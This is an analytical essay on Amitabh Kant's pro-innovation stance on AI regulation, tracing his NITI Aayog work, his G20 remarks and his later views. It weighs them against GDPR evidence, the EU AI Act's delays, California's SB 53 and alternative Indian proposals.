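# Amitabh Kant on AI regulation: the case for pro-innovation rules

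## Who Amitabh Kant is and where his view of AI rules began

Amitabh Kant is a retired Indian civil servant who argues that governments should write rules for artificial intelligence (AI) that leave room for innovation. He ran NITI Aayog, the Indian government's policy think tank, from February 2016 to June 2022. In those years it produced a national strategy for AI and two papers on the responsible use of AI. Kant then represented the prime minister in the G20, a group of large economies, until June 2025.

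Kant has joined a debate about how many binding duties a government should place on the people who build and use AI. The European Union (EU) chose a general law, the AI Act of 2024, which bans some uses and attaches duties to others. Kant thinks a country that regulates alone falls behind, and he gives the EU as his example. He wants people to judge AI by what it does for the poor. His position was somewhat different at first, and the documents and speeches from his years at NITI Aayog include more regulation than his later argument would suggest.

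### What his offices let him decide

Only three of Kant's government posts bear on AI. He was secretary of the Department for Industrial Policy and Promotion from 2014 to 2016, according to Outlook Business' *Amitabh Kant Quits as G20 Sherpa After 45 Years in Govt Service*. As secretary, he was the department's senior civil servant, who ran it and advised the minister, while the minister answered for its decisions. Kant worked there on Startup India, a programme for new companies, and on "ease of doing business", a campaign to cut the procedures firms must follow. This work gave him long practice in seeing rules from the point of view of the firms that must comply with them, though none of it was AI policy.

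NITI Aayog gave Kant influence over AI policy without the power to make it. The cabinet created the body in January 2015 to provide what NITI Aayog's *Objectives and Features* calls "directional and policy inputs", along with technical advice to ministries and states. The prime minister chairs it, which helps its advice get attention, but it cannot pass laws or fine companies. According to the Observer Research Foundation (ORF), an Indian think tank, confusion over whether NITI Aayog or the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) was in charge of AI helped delay India's national AI programme, until a committee under the government's principal scientific adviser chose the ministry in September 2020. NITI Aayog's two papers of 2021 were therefore advice to a government that had already put MeitY in charge.

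In July 2022 Kant became G20 sherpa. A sherpa negotiates the wording of the leaders' joint declaration on behalf of a head of government, but does not set domestic rules. Kant held the post when he spoke on AI regulation in June 2023, and BasisPoint Insight's *Amitabh Kant Retires After 45 Years In Public Service* (2025) credits him with a key role in getting governments to agree on the New Delhi declaration that year.

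Kant announced his resignation as India's sherpa on 16 June 2025 and said he now aimed to "support free enterprise, startups and think tanks" (IANS, 2025). He has been a private citizen since. CGIAR's undated profile, *Amitabh Kant*, still describes him as "presently" India's sherpa, but The Tribune (2026) correctly called him the former sherpa in February 2026. Anything he said about AI in 2026 was in a personal capacity, and he had already said he would help startups, which are among the firms that new rules would bind.

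Kant's own views are harder to separate from Niti Aayog's during his years in office. An introduction he signed as chief executive carries the institution's authority, but a conference remark may not. He sometimes made clear that he was giving his own view. Parul (2022) reported in *Niti Aayog CEO Amitabh Kant says policy should be pro-innovation, progressive* that he began with "My view is" when he told a Microsoft event in January 2022 that policy should be "pro-innovation, light touch and progressive".

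### Three kinds of regulation, and one loan

Kant has drawn on the ideas of "light-touch", "pro-innovation" and "risk-based" regulation, which people often confuse. To see how they differ, suppose a bank buys an AI system to screen loan applicants. The system predicts from each application whether the person will repay, and rejects the weakest applicants before a loan officer sees them.

Under light-touch regulation, the government relies on existing law, guidelines and voluntary commitments, and adds few binding duties. The bank would still have to obey the lending, consumer and privacy laws that applied when clerks did the screening, and its regulator might publish advice on fairness. But no new rule would require the bank to test the system for bias before using it. An applicant who was wrongly refused would have to seek a remedy under the older laws, if she learned that software had refused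 her.

Pro-innovation governance aims to get the most benefit out of AI while taking account of its risks. A regulator with this aim might first ask whether the system could help the bank lend to people with no credit history, whom it now turns away. It might then let the bank try the system in a regulatory sandbox, a trial of limited length and size in which the regulator relaxes some rules and watches what happens. Depending on how the trial went, the regulator could end up with lenient or strict rules for the loan system. Kant asked for such a sandbox for financial technology in about 2017. According to The Hindu, he wanted a single one to serve all four of India's financial regulators, and complained that regulators very often become "restrictors" when they should be "facilitators and creators". He also defended the sandbox as a way to protect consumers.

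Risk-based regulation makes the rules stricter as the possible harm grows, so somebody has to sort the uses first. A chatbot that tells applicants which papers to bring can do little damage, and the regulator could leave the bank to police it. The screening system can deny people credit because of their caste, religion or sex, or a proxy for them such as an address. The regulator might therefore require bias tests before launch, records open to an auditor, reasons for each refusal and a way to complain. The bank would have real compliance costs for the screening system and almost none for the chatbot.

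According to Communications Today's *Policy regime should be pro-innovation and progressive*, Kant used the phrase "light touch" at the Microsoft event to answer a question about how government policy in general keeps pace with technology, not to propose a regime for AI.

### The strategy of 2018

Work on an Indian AI strategy began in earnest around mid-2017 with a meeting that Kant chaired, according to a FactorDaily report that SwissCognitive (2018) republished. The finance minister gave NITI Aayog a formal mandate in the 2018 budget. The resulting discussion paper came out on 4 June 2018, according to SFLC.in's *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*.

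Kant signed the introduction to NITI Aayog's *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*. The acknowledgements credit four staff members, Arnab Kumar, Punit Shukla, Aalekh Sharan and Tanay Mahindru, with writing the report, so the introduction is the part that can be attributed to Kant. In it, he argued against relying on the market alone. He wrote that private effort alone in farming may be neither financially optimal nor efficient, and that the government has to step in and stay involved. He also wrote that India's approach should follow "optimisation of social goods, rather than maximisation of topline growth". Four years later he described a narrower role for the state. He told a conference that government should lay down the policy framework and the private sector should create wealth, with health, education and nutrition as the only other areas where government belongs, according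 to The Economic Times' *Govt should focus on public policy framework; wealth creation private sector's job* (2022).

The staff's chapter on ethics, privacy and security pulls two ways. On liability they floated a framework that is kind to developers:

- A person harmed by AI software would have to show negligence. Under strict liability, the alternative they set aside, it would be enough to show that the product did the harm.
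- "Safe harbours" would limit or remove liability for a developer who had taken appropriate steps to design, test, monitor and improve the product.
- Each company involved would pay only its own share of the damages.
- Nobody could sue over speculative or future harm.

These terms are hard on the refused loan applicant, because she would have to prove carelessness inside a system whose workings she cannot see. The staff conceded that most AI systems at the time were black boxes.

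The same authors wanted more law on data. They called for a data protection statute, further rules for each sector, and "much higher standards for privacy and protection" where AI tools take over decisions from people. They also listed the lack of formal rules on anonymising data as a barrier to AI adoption in India. Hospitals and banks may hold back from a technology because nobody has told them what is allowed, so a lack of rules can slow adoption, even though rules are more often blamed for slowing innovation.

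In the following months, Kant himself also called for both rules and room for innovation. LatestLY reported that in a November 2018 speech he asked for a strong privacy law and more room for private innovation. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2019, he proposed a global alliance for AI modeled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. According to Zee Business, he added, "You need broad norms but too many rules will stifle innovation." He was warning against too many rules, as he would in later speeches, but he also conceded that some norms are necessary. He did not say how many rules would be too many.

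### From principles to enforcement, 2020 and 2021

In 2020 NITI Aayog released a draft, the *Working Document*, on the problem that AI principles have no effect until someone is required to follow them. The draft is a set of slides without Kant's signature, and it opens with a disclaimer that the content does not necessarily reflect NITI Aayog's views. It is therefore weak evidence of what he thought, but it does show which ideas were under discussion in his organisation.

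The drafters wanted a "flexible risk-based approach" and an oversight body, the Council for Ethics and Technology, with seats for computer scientists, lawyers, social scientists, industry and civil society. The council would mostly advise, leaving enforcement to existing regulators, whom the drafters thought best placed for it. Private firms would begin with voluntary self-regulation. For high-risk uses, meaning those that could cause significant harm to individuals, the government might make compliance mandatory. Firms would then either declare their own compliance or submit to an independent audit, depending on the level of risk. The slides give credit lending as an example, with discrimination as its risk. The drafters credited the oversight body to the 2018 strategy, but the closest matches in that strategy's table of recommendations are ethics councils at research centres and a Centre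 for Studies on Technological Sustainability, which would take up ethical, privacy and legal issues. The table gives neither the job of coordinating regulators, so the idea seems to have expanded after 2018.

The finished papers followed in February and August 2021. Rajiv Kumar, NITI Aayog's vice chairman, signed both forewords. Kant signed the introductions, and staff wrote the chapters.

NITI Aayog's *Approach Document for India Part 1* (2021) sets out seven principles drawn from the Indian constitution, including safety, equality, non-discrimination, transparency and accountability. In his introduction, Kant wrote that measures could be "suitably calibrated according to the specific risk" of each application. He also noted that the paper covered only "narrow AI", meaning systems built for particular tasks. A box in the paper explicitly excludes artificial general intelligence and superintelligence.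 Few readers would have objected in early 2021, well before ChatGPT, but the exclusion meant that the Indian framework began with no guidance on the most capable general-purpose systems.

The August paper is the most detailed account of regulation that Kant put his name to. In its introduction he listed dangers including biased data, opaque systems, deepfakes and a wider digital divide, and then gave the rule as "greater the risk of harm, greater the regulatory scrutiny". He wrote that governments may prefer to let companies regulate themselves where the risk looks low. He also endorsed mandatory responsible-AI practices in public purchasing and in high-risk uses.

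Satish and Syal (2021), in *Approach Document for India*, added detail to the scheme. They wanted the lightest possible burden for low-risk systems, but warned that self-regulation may need mechanisms for complaints and accountability before it works. Where the risk is not yet known, regulators would use sandboxes and controlled deployments. If a system could violate fundamental rights or is highly likely to cause harm, they said, the government should consider closer scrutiny and make responsible practices compulsory. New legislation might come later, as high-risk uses matured; they gave predictive policing as an example that Indian evidence law did not yet cover. They cited the European Commission's proposal for an AI law, published that April, as a parallel to NITI Aayog's own approach.

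### The speech of 24 May 2021

Between the two papers, Kant spoke at an event on the ethics of AI held by the United Nations in India and O.P. Jindal Global University. According to a report by the news agency ANI, carried by LatestLY, he called for "robust and reliable enforcement" that protects citizens, government and businesses while promoting equal opportunity for research and innovation. He said any mechanism to regulate AI must be proportional to the risk and must balance innovation against responsible use. Most of this is the agency's paraphrase, so individual words may not be his. The substance is reliable enough, because Kant was stating his institution's position and Kumar made nearly the same point about proportion and balance in the August foreword.

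Kant supported some regulation in these years. He asked for enforcement and a strong privacy law, and he signed a paper that recommends compulsory duties for high-risk systems. He resisted having a large number of rules and applying the same rules to every use. His audience may also have affected what he emphasized. He stressed enforcement at a United Nations ethics event and a light touch at a Microsoft event eight months later. These views are compatible if the first is about dangerous uses and the second is about the general climate for business.

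The weak point is the measure of risk, on which the rest of the scheme depends. As ORF pointed out, the EU's proposal had a scale running from minimal to unacceptable risk, while NITI Aayog defined no scale and gave no method for scoring how likely or serious a harm was. NITI Aayog also had no plan for checking systems already in use, such as the facial recognition that Delhi and Tamil Nadu had adopted to take attendance in schools. A bank with a loan-screening system could not have told from the documents Kant signed whether the system required an audit.

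## His argument against heavy regulation, premise by premise

In May 2021 Kant asked for robust enforcement of AI rules, but from 2023, after he had become G20 sherpa, he spoke more about the drawbacks of rules. He is not known to have made that case about AI in a column, so readers have to piece it together from a speech, an interview and a later talk on general business regulation.

On 12 June 2023 Kant spoke in Goa to the G20's supreme audit institutions, the public bodies that audit government spending. According to Infinity Compliance's *Need pro-innovation regulations for AI*, which appears to be a repost of an Economic Times report, he said "Technology will always be ahead of government" and warned that the more regulation there is, "the more we will run the challenge of stopping innovation". He wanted G20 countries to leave entrepreneurs free to innovate within an ethical framework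 based on principles. He also acknowledged that AI could do harm, naming fake news and threats to privacy, according to PTI's *AI offers new opportunities; also brings threats to personal privacy* (2023).

In February 2025 he told YourStory, an Indian news site about startups, that rules for AI should be global. He argued that a country that regulates alone falls behind, and gave the EU as his example.

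Kant's November 2025 talk was about Indian business regulation as a whole, so it is evidence of how he thinks about rules but not of what he wants for AI. According to Devdiscourse's *Amitabh Kant Criticizes Regulatory Compliance Burdens in India* (2025), he blamed a "socialist mindset" for the regulatory burden on Indian firms. He called for impact assessments and for sunset clauses, which make a rule lapse unless somebody renews it.

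Put together, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Technology moves faster than government.
2. More regulation means less innovation.
3. A country that regulates alone falls behind, as the EU has.
4. Rules for AI should therefore consist of broad principles, and countries should agree on them globally.

### Can government keep up?

The EU's experience supports Kant here. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), legislators added the chapter on general-purpose models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, afterwards. In May 2023 the Commission asked two European standards bodies to write technical standards for the Act by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025, and the first standard appeared in October 2026. A firm that follows an official standard can presume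 that it complies with the law. Without a standard, it has to work out for itself what the law requires.

Mehra (2023), in *India Can Afford to Wait and Watch Before Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, concluded, as Kant would, that a comprehensive Indian law would soon be out of date. Sunil Mittal, chairman of the telecoms company Bharti Airtel, also said that governments are struggling to keep pace, but he argued that it would be "foolish" to wait for an accident before putting safeguards in place, according to Rediff's *Bharti Airtel Chairman Calls For Urgent AI Regulation Before Accidents Occur* (2026).

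Mittal has a point about timing. The EU's main duties will apply more than six years after the law was proposed. A government that starts only once the harm is visible will face a similar delay while the harm continues. Legislators can also amend a law faster than they can write one. In 2026 the EU added a ban on AI that generates sexual images of people without their consent. The ban applies from December 2026, about a year after the Commission proposed amending the Act.

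Kant said in Goa that governments can reduce risks only if they get early warning of them. But the first people to see a new danger in an AI system usually work for the company that built it, and the company may prefer to keep quiet. A legal duty to report serious incidents would give the government that warning, and it would not go out of date when the technology changes. The speed of technological change is therefore a good reason to avoid detailed technical rules, but not to avoid binding rules.

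### What rules do to innovation

The most useful evidence for Kant comes from a different law, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has restricted what firms may do with personal data since May 2018. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) studied its effect by tracking 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store every quarter from mid-2016 to late 2019.

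They started from a simple model. A developer launches an app if the revenue she expects, *r*, exceeds the cost of building it, *C₀*. GDPR raises the cost to *C₁* and cuts the revenue by *Δ*, because the developer can no longer use personal data as freely for advertising. She now launches only if *r − Δ* exceeds *C₁*. If her app already exists, she cannot recover the building cost, so she compares the remaining revenue with the cost of making the app comply. The model predicts that launches will start to fall before the law takes effect, because developers know it is coming, and that closures will cluster around the date it takes effect.

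Consistent with this, app launches fell by 47.2% after GDPR. The number of apps disappearing from the store rose from about 100,000 a quarter to 600,000 around the time the law took effect. The apps that closed accounted for only about 3.3% of total usage, so few people would have missed them. The missing launches matter more, because the number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40%, nearly as much as launches overall. This means the law prevented popular apps as well as unpopular ones. Janßen and colleagues estimated from this that consumers would lose about 32% of the benefit they get from apps in the long run, assuming the apps nobody launched were a random draw from all apps.

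But they had no control group. GDPR protects Europeans wherever an app's developer is based, so it was hard to find apps the law didn't affect. Within a year, 42.1% of the apps by EU developers disappeared, and the figure ranged from 37.7% to 50% for developers in six countries outside the EU, including India.

Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) had another explanation for the closures. In December 2017 Google announced that it would remove outdated apps, and in 2018 it carried out the first big purge in its store's ten years. Apple had always removed old apps, and the number in its store barely changed between the first and second quarters of 2018. Total downloads from Google's store rose by about 16% over the year. This evidence greatly weakens the claim about closures. The claim about launches holds up better, because Janßen and colleagues found that launches fell by about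 half in Apple's store too, which Google's purge cannot explain. In their survey of 650 German developers, one in seven said they had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven said they had decided not to release an app they had already developed.

So there is decent evidence that one broad law reduced the number of new products. How much of this applies to AI depends on the product. A small firm that builds a cheap application on somebody else's model is much like an app developer. A fixed compliance cost could stop it, and nobody knows in advance which of these firms would have made something valuable. A company that spends billions training a model is unlikely to give up over the cost of a safety report. GDPR also applied to nearly every app that handled personal data, while a risk-based AI law leaves most systems alone. Janßen and colleagues measured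 the losses from GDPR without putting a value on privacy, which did improve a little. The share of new apps that asked for at least one sensitive permission, such as access to a user's location, fell from about half to about 44%.

Kant's premise also leaves out cases in which a rule helps, as NITI Aayog's 2018 strategy had implied about anonymising data.

### Europe as the warning

The AI Act sorts systems by risk, as the NITI Aayog papers had proposed. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine banned practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition at work. High-risk uses are the next tier down and include sorting job applicants, marking exams and credit scoring. According to *Between Innovation and Oversight* (2025), providers of high-risk systems must meet transparency and data quality requirements, have the system assessed for conformity with the law, and monitor it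 after it goes on sale. In the earlier example, these rules would apply to the bank's loan-screening system. For its chatbot, the bank would mostly have to tell customers that they are talking to a machine.

Few of these duties apply yet. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to Digital Policy Alert, Parliament passed it on 16 June 2026 and the Council, which represents the member states, adopted it on 29 June. It came into force on 27 July, days before the high-risk duties would have started.

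| Part of the Act | Original date | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on eight practices | February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products | August 2027 | August 2028 |
| Ban on AI for non-consensual sexual images | None | December 2026 |

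When Kant held up the EU as a warning in February 2025, the AI Act had barely begun to apply. Its bans had taken effect on 2 February, along with a duty on firms to make sure their staff understand AI, as the law firm Cooley noted. Penalties did not start until August. Compliance with the Act therefore could not have put Europe behind.

Kant could reply that firms react to a law before it arrives, and the fall in app launches before GDPR would support him. He could also say that he meant European digital regulation in general. But Europe's lag predates the Act. According to *An Analysis of European Data and AI Regulations for Automotive Organizations* (2024), Germany invested about $7 billion in AI between 2013 and 2022, and the United States invested about $250 billion. The US has roughly four times as many people, so it invested about nine times as much per person. Eight of those ten years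 had passed before the Commission proposed the Act.

A lack of money is the obvious alternative explanation, though it may not be enough either. *Business and Regulatory Responses to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) casts doubt on the idea that European founders mainly lack venture capital, since only 46% of the AI companies that other firms had bought ever received any. Investment totals can also be skewed by a few huge deals, so a comparison between regions can depend on where two or three companies are based. IT infrastructure took 65% of European AI venture capital in 2025, according to *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (2026), but investment from one country accounts for most of that, and the share drops to 28% within the EU's 27 members. Market fragmentation is another possible explanation. A European startup that expands across the Union faces 27 systems of tax, company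 and insolvency law, and Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness blamed this fragmentation as well as regulation.

Having no AI law doesn't put a country ahead in AI either. India had no AI law in February 2025, and a year later Kant was still urging it to build its own models.

The GDPR figures also pose a problem for his argument whether or not GDPR caused the wave of closures. If it did, it hit developers in India and Israel about as hard as those in Europe, and a lone regulator does not fall behind the others, because everyone who sells to its citizens bears the burden. If it did not, Kant loses some of his more striking evidence that regulation destroys products. He can still point to the fall in launches, but that was not confined to European developers either.

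Legal scholars use the term "Brussels effect" for a related process, in which international firms adopt EU rules everywhere so they can keep selling in Europe. *Between Innovation and Oversight* raises the possibility that the AI Act will spread this way. *An Analysis of European Data and AI Regulations for Automotive Organizations* is more sceptical, arguing that Europe contributes too little to AI research to have the influence it had on privacy. If that argument is right, Kant's fear of regulating alone is more reasonable for AI than it was for data.

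The delays of 2026 also give him some support, since EU politicians presented them as reducing burdens and protecting competitiveness. But the amendments mostly changed dates, although White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) also records lighter requirements for some kinds of business. Raposo, who thinks the Act overregulates, called the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) and thought Brussels had only gained time. The missing standards were one of the official reasons for the delay, which suggests that the EU's trouble came at least partly from writing a law before it had the means to carry it out.

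### If global agreement never comes

Kant's preference for global rules makes sense if AI firms can move to wherever the rules are weakest. As G20 sherpa, he had seen governments with little in common agree on a text. But G20 declarations are not binding, and binding rules are much harder to agree on. According to Digital Watch's *Smart Regulation Rightsizing Governance for the AI Revolution*, panellist Bella Wilkinson argued that a universal consensus on AI governance is unattainable in the current political climate. She thought coalitions of countries could still align on some priorities.

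If Wilkinson is right, a country that waits for global rules will wait indefinitely. The problem is worse if every government accepts Kant's premise, because none will go first and there will be no working national law for others to copy or improve on. Mittal also wants a global framework, modeled on aviation, but he doesn't want India to wait for it.

California did go first, in a small way. Its law on frontier AI, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 with no global agreement or comparable federal law behind it. Large developers of the most capable models must publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days, and the law protects employees who raise concerns. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have kept their headquarters in the state and are still among the leading developers. New York has since passed a similar law. This is limited evidence, because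 California's law is less than a year old and its duties are light next to the EU's. The companies also had strong reasons to stay, since they were already in California, along with the engineers and investors they depend on. India would be trying to attract firms that could go elsewhere, although the size of its market gives it some bargaining power.

The case does show that "regulating alone" covers very different things. A duty to publish a safety plan does not carry the same risk of driving firms away as a duty to have every product assessed before sale, but Kant's premise treats them alike. In any case, fewer governments are now regulating alone. India's IT secretary, S. Krishnan, pointed out in July 2026 that the United States, once the loudest opponent of AI regulation, was now regulating access to certain frontier models, according to IANS's *India working on balanced AI regulatory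 framework with safeguards, innovation in focus* (2026).

### Ajay Kumar's case for an Indian law

Unlike Kant, Ajay Kumar, a former defence secretary with a similar background, wanted India to legislate without waiting for anyone. Kumar (2024), in *Regulation.ai@India*, noted that India had taken nearly five years longer than the EU to bring in a data protection law, and argued that it must not delay as long with AI. He also thought that India needed more protection than richer countries, because so many of its people have only recently come online and may not know what to watch out for. This directly challenges Kant, who thinks AI should be judged by what it does for the poor, because the people who stand to gain most from AI may also be the easiest to deceive with it.

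Kumar's scheme shares a good deal with the papers Kant signed in 2021. He wanted few restrictions on developing AI and rules that get stricter with risk. But he was specific where NITI Aayog had been vague. Independent professionals would assess each application before release and place it in one of three classes:

- Developers of limited-risk applications would certify themselves and tell users what they had declared.
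- Moderate-risk applications would have to follow norms set by a regulator, with periodic outside audits.
- High-risk applications would go through detailed scrutiny by the regulator before release. Those that could seriously affect human life, national sovereignty or public order would run only under government supervision, with a human involved in the decisions.

Every system would record how it reached its decisions, and people it harmed could get compensation. A bank with a loan-screening system would know whether it needed an audit, and an applicant it refused would have a basis for a complaint.

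One weakness in the scheme that Kant could exploit is that an outsider would have to assess even the chatbot that tells customers which papers to bring, just to establish that it is harmless. This is the kind of fixed cost that kept small developers out of the app market. Kumar also wanted no new inspectors, which would please Kant, but Kumar did not explain how a regulator would scrutinise high-risk systems without more staff. India's 2025 guidelines took a more voluntary approach.

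### Did Kant change his mind in 2026?

Kant's remarks at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi on 17 February 2026 seem inconsistent with his Goa speech. *Global South Must Build Its Own Multilingual AI Models* (Outlook Business, 2026) reports that he rejected the idea that regulation and innovation are at odds. He said that well-designed guardrails can help innovation and still provide accountability, and that this matters most in areas such as finance, where humans need to oversee the systems.

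Outlook Business paraphrased him, and no recording or second report has turned up to confirm the remark. New India Abroad's *AI must be designed as public infrastructure, accessible to all* (2026) quotes him directly from his session that day, including a call for AI "governed with trust", but doesn't mention guardrails. The Tribune's *Kant pitches AI as India's next leap in public infrastructure* doesn't include the remark either. It reports that he considered accountability frameworks important and wanted to move beyond ethical frameworks and policy principles towards real-world innovation. He probably did say something like what Outlook Business reported, but it would be unwise to rely on the wording.

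A column from the previous month is better evidence of Kant's views, since he co-wrote it. In BusinessWorld on 9 January 2026, Kapoor and Kant complained that Indian companies face 69,233 compliance requirements under 1,536 laws, and they suggested that India consider the British practice of removing two regulations for each new one. But they also wrote that "reform is not about less regulation; it is about better regulation". They asked for rules in proportion to risk, so that small firms would not bear the same burden as large ones, and praised Australia for making regulators compare at least three options before acting. They did not mention AI, but they named China among the countries with strong innovation ecosystems, and China has had binding rules on generative AI since 2023.

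Kant treated the amount of regulation as the problem in Goa, but in the column, and at the summit if Outlook Business reported him accurately, he treated the quality of the rules as at least as important. This weaker premise fits the evidence better and is close to what he signed in 2021, but it doesn't support a general objection to an AI law. He would have to argue that the burdens of a particular duty, such as testing a loan-screening system for bias, outweigh its benefits. The only duty he says he would accept in any of these statements is human oversight in finance.

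## Development gains, and the risks he counts and leaves out

If Kant has to weigh each duty against its benefits, the result depends on which benefits and harms he counts. The benefits he mentions are mostly better public services for poor people. At the India AI Impact Summit on 17 February 2026, he said AI could solve problems in health, education and agriculture, according to Lokmat Times' *India gives 33% more data to ChatGPT than US* (2026). In August he added nutrition and manufacturing. Outlook Business reported from the February session that his test is whether AI reaches the poorest people and improves their schooling, livelihoods and public services.

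AI could fail this test, and its results so far are not especially good. Ten cities with less than 10% of India's population have nearly half of its AI users, a concentration about three times that of the United States or Brazil, according to Business Today's *India's AI growth story has a gap* (2026). In OpenAI's *How India uses ChatGPT* (2026), only a little over 40% of Indian users have typically feminine names. But these figures leave out farmers who get AI advice from a state helpline without opening a chatbot, and Kant's plan depends on such services.

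### The payment system as a model

Kant wants India to deliver these services the way it built its digital public infrastructure (DPI), the shared identity and payment systems on which private firms build their own products. The best-known part is the Unified Payments Interface (UPI), which moves money between accounts at different banks. A non-profit company owned by banks runs UPI and offers open interfaces (APIs), which are published rules for connecting other software to it. Private firms compete to make the apps that customers see. Because these apps all connect to the same system, a shopkeeper can take a payment from somebody who uses a different app and bank. Kant credits open interfaces and open-source software for India's fast, cheap payments.

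He wants "a layer of digital public identity" for AI, with private companies competing on top of it. He probably meant infrastructure rather than identity. He doesn't list what the layer would contain in either report of the session.

Computing power, data and open models are the obvious candidates. A startup that wanted to answer farmers' questions by phone in Maithili, a language of Bihar, could rent subsidised processors from the government, download an open model, and train it further on a public collection of Maithili speech. Other startups could do the same, and farmers or state governments would choose between them. The government already provides some of this. In 2024 it allocated ₹10,300 crore (roughly $1.2 billion) over five years to its IndiaAI Mission, according to its press office, PIB. By October 2025 the mission was offering 38,000 graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that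 run most AI models, at what PIB called affordable rates.

The comparison with payments has several flaws. A customer knows within seconds whether a payment has arrived, but a farmer who gets bad advice about a pesticide may not find out until his crop fails, and even then he may not blame the advice. If fifty services use the same public model, they will also share its mistakes. Somebody would have to test the model in each language and for each use, and farmers would need somewhere to complain. Kant's development plan therefore creates a need for the sort of binding duties he has been slow to specify.

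The costs differ too, because an extra UPI payment costs almost nothing to process, while every answer from a large model uses computing power. The government would have to keep subsidising the service or let firms charge for it. A public model would also fall behind commercial ones within months, whereas an identity number can last a lifetime. India does not control the equipment either. Sen (2025), in *Building India's Data Centres*, found that Amazon, Microsoft and Google together hold 87% of the market for rented cloud infrastructure.

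An open public layer does not prevent market concentration either. PhonePe, which Walmart controls, and Google Pay together handle most UPI payments. UPI gave Indians cheap payments, which is a big achievement, but it did not spread market power widely. Kant wants AI to bring both low prices and widely spread market power.

A public layer would also make the state both a supplier and a regulator of AI. Pattanaik (2026), in *From Guidelines to Law*, favours building on DPI but wants an AI law that holds the state to the same standard as business. Kant's case for DPI includes no equivalent safeguard. If a state agency used the public model to decide who gets a food ration, a family it wrongly refused would need at least as much protection as the loan applicant a bank turned down.

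### The risks on his list

Kant's main worry about AI is who will benefit from it. At the February session he warned that investment on the current scale could produce a "highly inequal society" if a few people or companies kept control of the technology. He said systems built for a few dominant languages would exclude large populations. He also said that companies are improving their models with data from the Global South and could eventually sell those models back to it at high prices. Philip Thigo, Kenya's technology envoy, said at the same session that many Kenyans already cannot afford a ChatGPT subscription, which costs about $20 a month.

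Kant usually supports the point about data with a statistic, but the statistic keeps changing. In December 2025 he said that ChatGPT had about 33% more monthly users in India than in the United States, according to New Kerala's *Amitabh Kant's Warning*. In February 2026 he said that Indians were giving ChatGPT "33% more data" than Americans were. Outlook Business reported the same remark as a claim that India contributes nearly 33% of the data global companies use to refine their models. By August the figure was 22% of "the global data", according to Business Today's *BT India@100* (2026).

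Kant probably turned a figure about users into one about data, and a reporter then probably changed "a third more than the United States" to "a third of the total". Even the figure about users is doubtful. Kanchwala (2025), in *India Leads ChatGPT Usage Globally, Surpasses US By A Fair Margin*, reported that India had 13.5% of ChatGPT's users and the United States 8.9%, which means India had about 52% more. In February 2026 OpenAI called India only "one of the largest markets" and gave no breakdown of training data by country. Both versions of the 33% claim about data are therefore unsupported.

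The 22% is close to a different statistic, India's share of the data generated worldwide. In *Economic Survey 2025-26*, Kannan reported an estimate of nearly 20% by Nasscom, the Indian software industry's association, and Sen gives about the same share. But that figure covers data of every kind, presumably including video traffic and payment records, most of which never reach an AI company.

Kant's argument does not depend on an exact number, because Indians use these products heavily and companies can learn from how people use them. His prediction about prices is weaker. In his Hindustan Times column *Made in India AI, for India and the world*, Kant (2025) accused OpenAI of "predatory pricing" because it was spending $1–2 billion a month to attract users with a free service. Predatory pricing is profitable only if the company can raise its prices once its rivals have gone. Open models that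 anybody can download make this harder, and Kant has praised their best-known maker, the Chinese company DeepSeek.

He is much less worried about jobs. In August 2026 he said that people raise this fear whenever technology changes, and that earlier technologies "actually created more jobs". He pointed to a shortage of AI engineers and data scientists, and said India must completely transform its curriculum. A month earlier he called for AI education to start much sooner in schools and colleges, according to Open Magazine's *Why Amitabh Kant says India doesn't need to win the AI Race*.

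History supports him on the total number of jobs over the long run. But his own test is how people at the bottom fare, and a rising total can hide large losses for them. A 45-year-old call-centre worker is unlikely to become a machine-learning engineer, however good the new curriculum is. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, and people moved to others. If AI can learn those new tasks too, the historical pattern is a poor guide. Kant gave no evidence that AI will follow it.

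### What he wants the state to do

Kant dislikes regulation, but he does not advocate small government in AI. In April 2025, while still G20 sherpa, he told a startup event that India must not become a "technological colony" of the West or anyone else. He wanted "sovereign frontier models" built on Indian data and a complete AI industry, "not just the application layer", according to IANS's *Amitabh Kant urges Indian startups to build homegrown AI* (2025). In his October column he argued that self-reliance would help startups and attract investment, produce models that fit India's languages and culture, and protect national security.

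American export policy had provided a good example of the danger. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that capped the number of advanced AI chips most countries, including India, could buy. The Trump administration revoked it in May, before companies had to comply. In these sources, Kant objects to American policy in general, not to this rule specifically. At the launch of a report on India's digital economy, he cited DeepSeek as proof that good engineering can succeed despite US restrictions, and said "We cannot be colonies of the USA and China", according to Outlook Business' *India Can't be US, China's Colony* (2025). In the column he complained that US policies "seek to import data and actively export AI". His worry still applies after the rule's revocation because the US could cap chip sales again.

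Private companies can cut a country off too. Sen describes how Microsoft, after sanctions, suspended cloud services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner with Russian investors.

In December 2025 Kant compared India's roughly 30,000 GPUs with the five million or so that he said a planned project by OpenAI and the chipmaker Nvidia would have. He wanted private and foreign investment to close the gap, along with public computing marketplaces and programmes to attract researchers. But he also wanted a strict rule that foreign models must run on infrastructure inside India and that no user data from applications built on large language models may leave the country.

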